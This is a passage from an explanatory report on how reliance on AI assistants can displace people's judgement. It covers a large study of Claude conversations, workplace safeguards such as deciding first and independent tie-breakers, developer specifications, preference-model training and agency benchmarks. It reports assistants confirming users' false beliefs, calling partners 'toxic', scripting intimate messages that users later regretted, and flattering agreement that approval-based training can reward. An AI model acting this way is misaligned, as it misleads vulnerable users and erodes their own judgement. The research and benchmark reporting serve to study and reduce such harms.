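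Sharma and colleagues hold that people can also lose a skill without becoming less empowered. A navigator who once steered by the stars and now uses GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants. Losing a skill disempowers people only when they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on it. Deference is not disempowering in itself either, since children reasonably defer to their parents.

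A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actual disempowerment. In their analogy, a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because the doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what the patient believes about their own health. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant whether to leave a partner creates the potential for the assistant's values to override their own. If the user follows the advice and later says they ignored their instincts, that is evidence of actual disempowerment.

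The main weakness of this criterion is that nobody has a clear test for authentic values. Friends, books and arguments change people's values, and people often regard the change as growth. If an assistant persuades someone that jobs matter more than the forest, an observer needs a way to tell persuasion from distortion. One natural test is whether the person would approve of the change if they understood how it came about, but this is a form of reflective endorsement and has the same difficulties.

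### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues applied this framework to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Software first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from software-written summaries of similar conversations. In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

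Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was even rarer.

Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture, and under 1% on software development. These percentages include moderate cases, so they can't be compared with the figure of one in 1,300.

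The false beliefs mostly started as users' own suspicions, for example that relatives or government agencies were watching them. The assistant agreed, and users built on each confirmation. When users asked for value judgements about people in their lives, the assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". For actions, it most often wrote complete messages or plans. In one group of conversations, it scripted romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one.

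The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). They detected no actual distortion of value judgements. One summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words were not their own. But regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases, so they cannot show how often people who send scripted messages regret it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of actual disempowerment are probably higher, because people may have regrets without telling the assistant.

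Both potential and actual disempowerment were more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. People in distress may be easier to influence, but they may also raise the subjects where influence is most likely, so the correlation does not establish causation.

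The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot explain the whole increase. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed, because as models get better at basic tasks, fewer people complain about failures and troubling conversations become a larger share of those rated. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause.

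A high user rating is poor evidence that someone's reliance is healthy. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. They may also have good reasons for wanting to defer. The researchers then tested a preference model, a program used in training to score replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. On 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite disempowering replies, selecting the replies it scored highest barely changed how common such replies were.

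The study covers only one company's assistant, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. It also treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow anyone over time. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise estimates.

### Being able to supervise the AI and manage without it

The fourth criterion is that healthy reliance leaves people able to notice the AI's mistakes, stop it, and get the work done another way. Someone can hold accurate beliefs and act on their values today but be helpless when the AI fails, as the driver is when her phone battery dies. Bainbridge's account of process operators and the case of the accountants who lost their software both support this criterion.

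As with the policy officer's sign-off, the authority to intervene is not enough. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of high-frequency trading, where no human can react in time to stop a trade.

The strongest objection to keeping these abilities is that the practice required can cause harm or take up time. At her current rates, the doctor misses 20 more of every 100 growths without the AI than with it. If practice restored her old skill, she would still miss 10 more. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this harm but take up her time. Nobody could keep up every skill they might one day need if a machine failed.

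The criterion is more reasonable when applied to a whole organisation and to failures that would do serious harm. A hospital can keep enough doctors in practice to cover an outage, a driver can carry a paper map, and the shop owner can find a programmer who would repair his code. These arrangements protect people only if they work in time, and a programmer who can't come until next week is no help to a shop that orders fresh food every morning.

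### The worth of exercising judgement

The first four criteria can all treat judgement as a means to something else. Another view is that making one's own judgements is part of living well and of becoming a good person. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

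In *Moral deskilling and upskilling in a new machine age*, Vallor compares moral skills to the practical skills of machinists and artisans, which lost economic value when machines took over their work. The same automation led engineers and office workers to develop new skills, and in Vallor's view technology could likewise weaken or strengthen moral skills. She thinks these skills matter because people need them to develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character.

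People learn to apologise or break bad news partly by doing it badly and seeing how the other person reacts. The man with the scripted messages misses this practice each time he asks the AI what to say. In a pessimistic forecast for 2035, Charles Ess expects AI to undermine people's opportunities to acquire and practise virtues.

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, so a finished product is only a trace of it. They believe that judgement and practical wisdom form slowly through difficult, uncertain work, and that capable assistants make this work especially tempting to hand over. Even a tool that always gave the right answer would take away people's opportunities to develop judgement.

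Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, propose the rule that people should not delegate to an opaque AI system by default. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. A commander who can handle today's threats might still let a system intercept incoming missiles if she expects more threats tomorrow and would otherwise have too little judgement left for later decisions. If she still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she delegated unnecessarily.

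The rule suits a commander who chooses when to delegate, but it would be hard to follow in an office where the AI assistant drafts everything. It also leaves little in reserve for an emergency, and tired people often misjudge how tired they are. Wood and Rebera admit they have no sure way to protect a narrow skill that people always delegate first.

They also defend human judgement mostly because it is useful. For example, a trained soldier may see a reason not to shoot an enemy who is bathing, where a targeting system detects only a lawful target. This argument would be much weaker if an AI learned to notice such things reliably. It would still be possible to argue that some acts matter because a particular person does them. An apology that somebody else composed and decided to send is hardly an apology. This reasoning is convincing for apologies and love letters, but much less so for routine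 tasks like reordering stock.

The strongest objection to this criterion is that it can put one person's development ahead of the interests of the people who depend on them. If the doctor turns the AI off to exercise her own judgement, her patients bear the risk. The evidence for long-term harm is also thin. Richardson and colleagues report that no randomised trial has followed judgement and similar capacities over the years in which they usually develop.

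### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies each criterion to the four cases.

| Criterion | Satellite navigation | Working code, no lesson | Scripted intimate messages | Doctor with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better results** | Healthy | Healthy if the code works | Unclear, because he may get warmer replies but be less well known | Healthy if the AI is nearly always on |
| **Reflective endorsement** | Healthy for most drivers | Healthy unless he wants to learn | Varies, and some people regret it | She may approve, but her patients bear the cost |
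| **Accurate beliefs, own values, fitting actions** | Healthy | Healthy if the program does what he intends | Unhealthy if the words are not what he means | Healthy with the AI on, unhealthy with it off |
| **Can supervise and manage without** | Unhealthy if getting lost would be dangerous | Unhealthy if nobody can check or repair it | Unhealthy if he cannot talk to her himself | Unhealthy |
| **Exercise of judgement** | Little at stake | Little at stake | Unhealthy | Unhealthy if she stops looking for herself |

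Satellite navigation raises few concerns by any of the criteria, although an ambulance driver would need a backup. The scripted messages raise the most, but relying on them can still be healthy. A man who knows what he wants to say but writes poorly in his girlfriend's language may express himself better with a script. The criteria conflict most in the cases of the code and the doctor, where good results today come with a weaker ability to manage without the AI.

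Asking who would suffer from a mistake settles much of this disagreement. The driver and the shop owner would bear most of the harm themselves, so their own considered approval should usually decide the matter. If the shop's program also stored customers' card details, somebody would need to be able to check it, whatever the owner preferred.

The doctor's mistakes harm her patients, so results and her ability to cope without the AI should come before her preferences. Her hospital could keep the AI on almost all the time, or keep her in practice for the days when it's off. It has no good reason to let her switch between working with and without the AI with no practice and no record of her unaided detection.

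The girlfriend also has a stake in the messages because she thinks he wrote them. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude expects that a person would be upset to learn how it was influencing them. That guidance is about Claude's conduct, but it is a good test for the man too. If she would be hurt to learn who wrote the messages, his approval is not enough.

### When reliance changes the judgement behind the approval

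Reflective endorsement works only if people can still judge their own reliance well. Some evidence from Sharma and colleagues suggests they often can't. Most users who had acted on false beliefs kept believing them, and conversations with signs of such beliefs also received more approval than average. Conversations in which people had acted against their values received much less, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify them. People can sometimes tell that a message did not sound like them, but they can't tell that a belief is false from how it feels to hold it.

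Reliance can distort approval in less dramatic ways. For example, the Turkish students with the plain chatbot and the people who edited AI drafts misjudged how the AI had affected them. A claims handler who can no longer value a claim herself may sincerely approve of relying on the system because doing without it has become so hard. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to limited options "adaptive preferences".

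But a changed judgement isn't always a worse one. Someone who once insisted on doing accounts by hand may come to think, correctly, that they were wasting their evenings. If people always deferred to their earlier judgement, they could never learn that they had been wrong about what mattered. Anthropic hopes that AI will help people "reflect in ways they would endorse", but the same problem applies to reflection, because someone whose judgement is distorted may also endorse the way they reflect.

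The test is more useful when there is independent evidence about the reliance. Before the claims handler starts using the system, her manager can ask which skills she would be sorry to lose and write down her answer. A year later, he can show her that answer beside her unaided scores and a record of how often she changed a valuation. Richardson and colleagues describe a trial with 704 learners which suggests that such information can change behaviour. When learners were told how they had used an assistant, they asked it for the answer less often and later did better without it. Rewards for using less help had no effect.

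The manager should ask her again after she has worked without the system for a few weeks, so that she can compare the two from recent experience. He should hold that conversation without the assistant, which might agree with whatever she prefers. If she has changed her mind and can explain what she has learned, her new view deserves weight. If her only reason is that she can no longer do the work, her approval is evidence that she depends on the system but little evidence that the system is good for her.

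Even this would not help someone who has come to believe their family is spying on them. They could approve of their conversations with the AI both before and after a break, and still be wrong about their family. When reliance may have led to a false belief, someone has to check the belief itself.

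## Arranging the work so that human judgement counts

Asking the policy officer to take more care over her next memo would probably change little, since neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias in the older research. Her department can do more by changing how she and the assistant work together. It can decide who forms a view first, how to combine the two views, what she must do before accepting a draft, what she learns about her own use of the assistant, how to divide the job between them, and how often she works without the assistant.

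### Who goes first

The easiest change is for the person to record a view before seeing the AI's. For a memo, a few lines are enough: the preferred option, the main reason for it, and a fact that would change her mind. She should send them to a colleague or save them with a timestamp to show that they came first, because a view written after reading the AI's draft may repeat it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite a study in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after deciding alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, and found that people tend to keep their first answers. When people had the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was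 right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Deciding first therefore takes a few minutes and makes people somewhat reluctant to change their answers, although these figures don't show what the same people would have done if they had seen the advice first.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's is a mistake when the person has no basis for one. A new analyst who guesses the answer to a question outside her field may then defend the guess. She could instead write down what a good answer would have to cover, and judge the AI's draft against that. Recording an answer first is also a mistake when the delay would do more harm than a poor decision, as it might for an ambulance dispatcher.

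### Combining two independent views

Once a person and an AI have each judged a case, someone has to combine their answers. Usually the AI advises and the person decides. Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's advice.

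Suppose two grants officers and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions. Each officer is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| First officer | AI | Share of cases | Share the procedure gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 14% | 9.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | 16.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 82.6% |

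The procedure beats the AI alone by 2.6 points. If the first officer took advice as people did on average in the ten datasets, keeping 80% of her right answers and accepting 34% of valid corrections, she would be right only about 75% of the time.

Independence helps because one judge may be right where another is wrong. If the second officer had seen the AI's answer first, she might have repeated its mistake. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) adds that people and AI systems may draw on different information, such as an officer's experience of local charities, which also makes their mistakes less alike.

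In the real data, the procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. The second person often got the same cases wrong as the AI. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so it would suit an organisation less well if the AI's mistakes were the most harmful ones.

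Berger and colleagues worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided from more than 41,000 existing judgements, rather than running the procedure live. In practice, the first person might try less hard if she knew that a colleague would settle disagreements. The data also covered only choices between two options, so a team writing memos could use the procedure for the recommendation but not for the argument.

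The main drawback is the need for a second person, who had to step in on about a fifth to a half of the cases, depending on the dataset. That person should be one of the stronger judges. When the weakest third of participants had a tie-breaker from the strongest third, their accuracy was 17 points higher than with AI advice. When the tie-breaker came from the weakest third, their accuracy was slightly lower than with AI advice.

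The procedure is a mistake when the AI is much more accurate than the people working with it. If the grants team's AI were right 95% of the time, the same two officers would lower the accuracy of the final decisions to about 89%.

### Friction before acceptance

Cognitive forcing interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think before accepting an answer. Doctors do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca and colleagues tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the three forcing versions, people chose before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The simpler versions showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

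| When the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing versions | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the wrong advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people found the ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. With forcing, they may have rejected more good advice along with the bad. The three forcing versions did not differ reliably, so deciding first may help mostly because it makes people pause.

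People in this experiment rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale, but they were not reliably less willing to use them. Accounts of the experiment often say that people disliked these versions, but the evidence for this is a correlation, in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to rate the system they had used less favourably. When the AI was wrong, forcing made only people who enjoy effortful thinking reliably better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

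Later studies are less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see a language model's advice, and answer again. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages and advice that only implied the answer all reduced overreliance, but generally did not help people rely on the model when they should. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on it.

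In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not reliably fewer than people with no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no prompt. These results only weakly support their conclusion that questioning assumptions works best.

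Their interviews do show how a prompt can help. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When prompted for the draft's assumptions, they noticed that the plan relied on information the task hadn't supplied. A prompt that sends someone back to the evidence like this is more promising than a checkbox.

Adding friction to every routine decision is a mistake, because people learn to click through it. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A department could reserve friction for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

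### Feedback on what people hand over

People often don't notice how much of a task they have handed to an AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial with 704 learners mentioned in the last section, tested whether telling them would help. Participants practised fractions with an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some received a short message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice on the next problem. The message did not tell them how much help to ask for. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for. Everyone then took a test without AI.

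| Practised with | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of someone asking for a full answer, and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 50% compared with using AI without feedback. The second result is uncertain because its margin of error just includes no effect. People with feedback were about as likely as others to ask for at least one answer, but less likely to keep asking. After asking for one full answer, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% without feedback.

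The trial did not show that feedback raised unaided performance above that of people who had no AI (67% against 65%). AI without feedback had not reliably lowered scores, so there was little harm for feedback to undo. The test came straight after one short session, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

An office could adapt the idea by giving each person a monthly summary of which recommendations and reasons came from the assistant. This takes little work beyond keeping the records. The summary would waste the time of someone like the shop owner, who doesn't want to learn to code. It would also backfire if managers used it to rank staff, because staff would then have a reason to hide their use of AI.

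### Dividing the roles

In *Human-AI Collaboration: From Paradoxes to Patterns*, Weiss (2026) describes four ways to divide work, which differ in how independently the AI works and whether it acts without being asked.

| Pattern | Suits | Main cost | What the person does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Work the person knows how to do but has not yet put into words | Fixed instructions make surprises harder to notice | Tries a prompt, studies the answer and revises |
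| Delegation | Self-contained tasks that people understand well | The person stops paying attention to the output | Checks a selection and takes the task back if results are poor |
| Assistance | Skilled work with routine parts | A part may not fit the whole | Checks each part against the purpose of the whole task |
| Co-creation | Work that needs several perspectives | The person's ownership weakens | Invites the AI's view, then reasserts their own |

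The policy officer could use a different pattern for each part of her memo. She could delegate the table of costs, have the assistant flag inconsistent figures as she writes, and ask it to argue against her preferred option. She would still decide how to weigh cost against the number of households helped. In the experiment on car features, people's ideas were more varied after questions from the model than after its rewrites.

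Weiss offers no experimental data. His opening claim that people and AI perform better together than alone conflicts with the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, although their latest one gives some support to dividing the work.

The patterns assume an expert who can judge the output, so Weiss says they do not directly apply to learners. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler division based on their experience as researchers and teachers. They think that asking an AI to explore concepts after attempting a problem does not harm skill, but that having it write a first draft without any planning does.

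Dividing the work takes time, since someone has to specify the parts and fit them back together. Dividing it is a mistake when doing the routine part gives people the knowledge they need for the difficult part. An analyst who never handles the raw figures may not notice when one of them is absurd.

### Scheduled unaided practice

United States rules require airline pilots to keep in practice. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator can count. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable.

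Aviation is a precedent for scheduled practice, but it does not prove that a particular schedule works. Counting landings also does not measure the thinking skills that gave pilots the most trouble in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues. An office could make the same mistake by having staff type one memo a month without AI, when they need to practise judging unusual cases and finding errors.

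None of the medical or software studies described earlier compared people with and without scheduled practice. If AI caused the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice may also need feedback, which a team can provide by using old cases with known outcomes.

Practising without the AI takes up the time that the AI would have saved. A team can start with one practice case a month and adjust the interval after each retest. Practice is wasted on a skill that nobody will need again, and it is wrong to practise on a live case if someone could suffer from a mistake that the AI would prevent.

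### One analyst's month

Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst writes ten recommendations a month on whether a council should renew a contract. Each takes four hours with an AI assistant and eight without it. He does one of the ten alone for practice.

| Choice | What happens | Extra time a month |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | He spends 15 minutes writing down his view of each of the nine other contracts | 2 h 15 min |
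| Combining views | He spends five minutes comparing each view with the assistant's, and a colleague spends an hour on each of three disagreements | 3 h 45 min |
| Friction | He spends 20 minutes tracing the most important claim in each draft to its source | 3 h |
| Feedback | He reads a summary of what he handed over | 30 min |
| Dividing roles | He spends five minutes deciding which parts of each job the assistant may do | 45 min |
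| Unaided practice | He writes one recommendation alone | 4 h |
| Total | | 14 h 15 min |

One of the contracts is for maintaining parks. The analyst has the assistant tabulate invoices and missed visits, but decides for himself how much reliability matters. He writes that the council should drop the supplier because it missed too many visits. The assistant, which has not seen his view, recommends renewal because the price is low. A colleague reads the papers without seeing either recommendation and also favours dropping the supplier.

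The assistant then drafts the case for doing so and mentions 12 missed visits. When the analyst checks the log, he finds that the council cancelled two of them, and corrects the figure. At the end of the month, his summary shows that the assistant supplied the main reason in six of the nine recommendations. He decides to write the reasons himself next month, and picks a contract with an unusual dispute for his next unaided case.

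The ten recommendations now take 54 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 40 hours if he skipped all these steps and 80 hours without the assistant. The steps use up about 36% of the time the assistant saves.

### Deadlines and output targets

At that pace, 40 hours of work produce about seven recommendations. If his manager still expects ten, the analyst will have to cut something, and these steps are the easiest to cut because the finished document doesn't show whether he did them. He might write his "first" view after reading the draft, or tell his colleague which answer he prefers. The records would look complete though the steps had stopped working.

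Review at the software company described earlier thinned similarly as the volume of code grew. Berger and colleagues also warn that people may default to an AI's answer when they are short of time and know that the AI usually does better than they do.

A manager who wants the steps to last has to reduce the target or apply the steps to fewer cases. If the analyst used the first three steps and the division of roles only for the three most important contracts, one of which led to a disagreement, the extra time would fall to 7 hours and 45 minutes, including the monthly summary and the unaided case. Rewarding accuracy as well as volume would also help, since people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected wrong advice more often when they were both paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback.

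Before a busy period, the manager should decide which step to drop first. General prompts are a reasonable step to drop, given the weak results of the later studies. Unaided practice needs a fixed date, because postponing it causes no immediate problems.

### When to delegate the whole task

Sometimes none of these steps is worth the time. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A human tie-breaker adds little except noise in such a case, and people would have done better by following the AI more often.

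Delegating a task fully to an AI is the better choice when the AI is more accurate at it than a person working alone or with the AI, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the organisation could cope if the AI failed. Sorting incoming invoices by department might meet these conditions, but deciding which families lose a benefit would not, even with an accurate AI, because a mistake could do serious harm before anyone corrected it.

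The organisation should then say openly that the AI decides, instead of having a person approve everything unread. It still needs someone to check a random sample and take the task back if quality falls. Suppose the AI normally gets 5% of invoices wrong, and a clerk checks a random 50 each month and raises the alarm if six or more are wrong. If the error rate rose to 15%, she would have about a 78% chance of raising the alarm in the first month. While it stayed at 5%, she would raise a false alarm about once every 26 months.

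## What the assistant itself can do

The analyst spent much of his extra 14 hours making up for how the assistant works. He wrote down his view of each contract first because the assistant opened with a finished recommendation. He traced claims to their sources because the drafts did not show which figures the assistant had chosen or left out. An assistant that asked for his view first and pointed out its choices would have saved him some of that time.

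### Six behaviours that affect displacement

The policy officer's memo shows what an assistant could do differently.

| Behaviour | More likely to displace her judgement | Less likely to displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Writes the whole memo from a one-line request | Asks which option she favours and why, then drafts |
| Editing | Reorders the argument when she asks for smoother prose | Smooths the prose and lists any problems of substance separately |
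| Number of answers | Recommends option A | Makes the best case for each option |
| Its own choices | Leaves out rural households without telling her | Tells her that it left them out, and why |
| Disagreement | Drops a correct cost figure when she objects | Keeps the figure, shows the calculation and lets her decide |
| Long documents | Continues in whatever direction the text has taken | Points out that the text has moved away from her notes |

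Asking questions before drafting has the best experimental support. In the experiment on car features, questions led to more variety and ownership than rewrites did. Support for the other five comes mainly from what researchers know about how displacement happens.

Offering several answers helps only if they really differ. An assistant that writes three versions of the argument for option A has still chosen option A. Pointing out the assistant's choices matters because the officer cannot question a decision she doesn't know it made. It also helps her meet Anthropic's condition that people's trust in a source should respond to how reliable it is.

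### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic describes several of these behaviours in its constitution for Claude. A user who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so Claude should leave the content alone. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but doesn't have to fix them. If it disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The right kind of help also changes when a user has said they want to learn.

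OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the first version, whose defaults included asking clarifying questions when necessary, helping "without overstepping" and not trying to change anyone's mind. In a later version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also wanted its models to behave "more like a firm sounding board" and less like a source of praise.

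OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in September 2025 the company added rules for assistants that act on a user's behalf. The assistant may take only the actions that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should disclose any irreversible effects. The notes also describe an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which affects whether they keep disagreeing when they have good reason to.

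Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they expect a model to decide what to do. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and asks Claude to consider a user's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can override. OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. The difference may be small in ordinary cases, and under either approach an officer who asks for a full draft straight away should normally get one.

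Both companies acknowledge that these documents describe intended behaviour and that their models do not always comply. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models. Anyone choosing an assistant therefore needs evidence of how it behaves as well as the developer's description.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also launched separate assistants for education, as Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues note in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). A separate study mode reduces guesswork about whether a student wants to learn, because she chooses the mode herself. It doesn't help a student who leaves it off when a deadline is near. The closest evidence on such modes comes from the guided tutor in the Turkish school trial, but that tutor had correct solutions to every problem, which a general study mode would not have.

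### How approval becomes a reward

One reason models fall short may be the way developers train them. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, which gives each reply a score. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

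P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the assistant can either write the officer a complete memo or ask her which option she favours. If 75% of raters prefer the memo, the preference model learns to score it about 1.1 points higher than the question. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. After enough examples like this, the assistant tends to write the memo without asking.

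Replying to B might have left the officer better able to defend the memo to her director, or to write the next one alone. But the raters see only the two replies, so this long-term benefit affects the score only if they think of it. Agreement can also earn a higher score, since a rater with a mistaken view may prefer the reply that supports it. Comparing single replies can also miss gradual change, because an assistant could take over during a session of 30 exchanges without any single reply looking like a takeover.

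Developers can ask raters to consider the user's long-term interests, or train a model on written principles. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in Claude's training. OpenAI has committed to optimising replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Both companies still have to measure benefit, and a thumbs up is much easier to collect than evidence of what a user can do without help a year later.

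It is unclear how much of the problem comes from training on approval. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had little effect on how often disempowering replies occurred. Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between training models to follow instructions and supporting people's control over their own lives, but found no consistent link between such training and the behaviours they measured. OpenAI gives other reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the document and can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right replies for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

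### What evaluations have found

Sturgeon and colleagues tested how well 25 models supported human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions. They used a language model to write 500 requests for each of six behaviours. A second model, OpenAI's o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted some for each fault. For example, a reply to a student lost seven points for giving the final answer.

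| Behaviour | What the simulated user did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Stated an unusual value that conflicted with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Included one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asked the model to make a major life decision for them | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asked for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
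| Maintain social boundaries | Proposed a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Left out crucial information | 24.2% |

The result for learning is the most striking, because the users had asked not to be told the answer, yet the typical reply explained everything and then stated it. Such a reply serves neither the user's wishes nor their learning. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on learning at 62.0%, while the best OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%.

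Newer models did better on some behaviours and worse on others. Four of the latest models scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% in the 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the fourth. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, yet scored lowest (25.1%) at respecting unusual values. Such an assistant might ask the policy officer good questions and still steer her towards the cheaper option when she cares more about reaching poor households.

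People disagree about what counts as supporting agency. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, o3's scores agreed moderately well with their average score (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual people's scores agreed less well with the average of everyone else's (0.32). The test covered only single replies to invented requests in English. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to maximise these scores. A model trained only to ask clarifying questions, for instance, could learn to ask them when nothing was unclear.

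*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer evaluation that covers longer conversations and 2026 models. It tested ten models on 809 criteria, some adapted from HumanAgencyBench. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in conversations of up to six exchanges, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the tested model had shown a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one.

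| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Learning had the lowest scores of all 14 areas. The models did much better at creative help, such as refining a user's own ideas, showing the helpful behaviour 80.5% of the time. They offered teenagers small steps to try alone about 27 percentage points less often than they did adults, though that comparison covers only 30 conversations for each age group.

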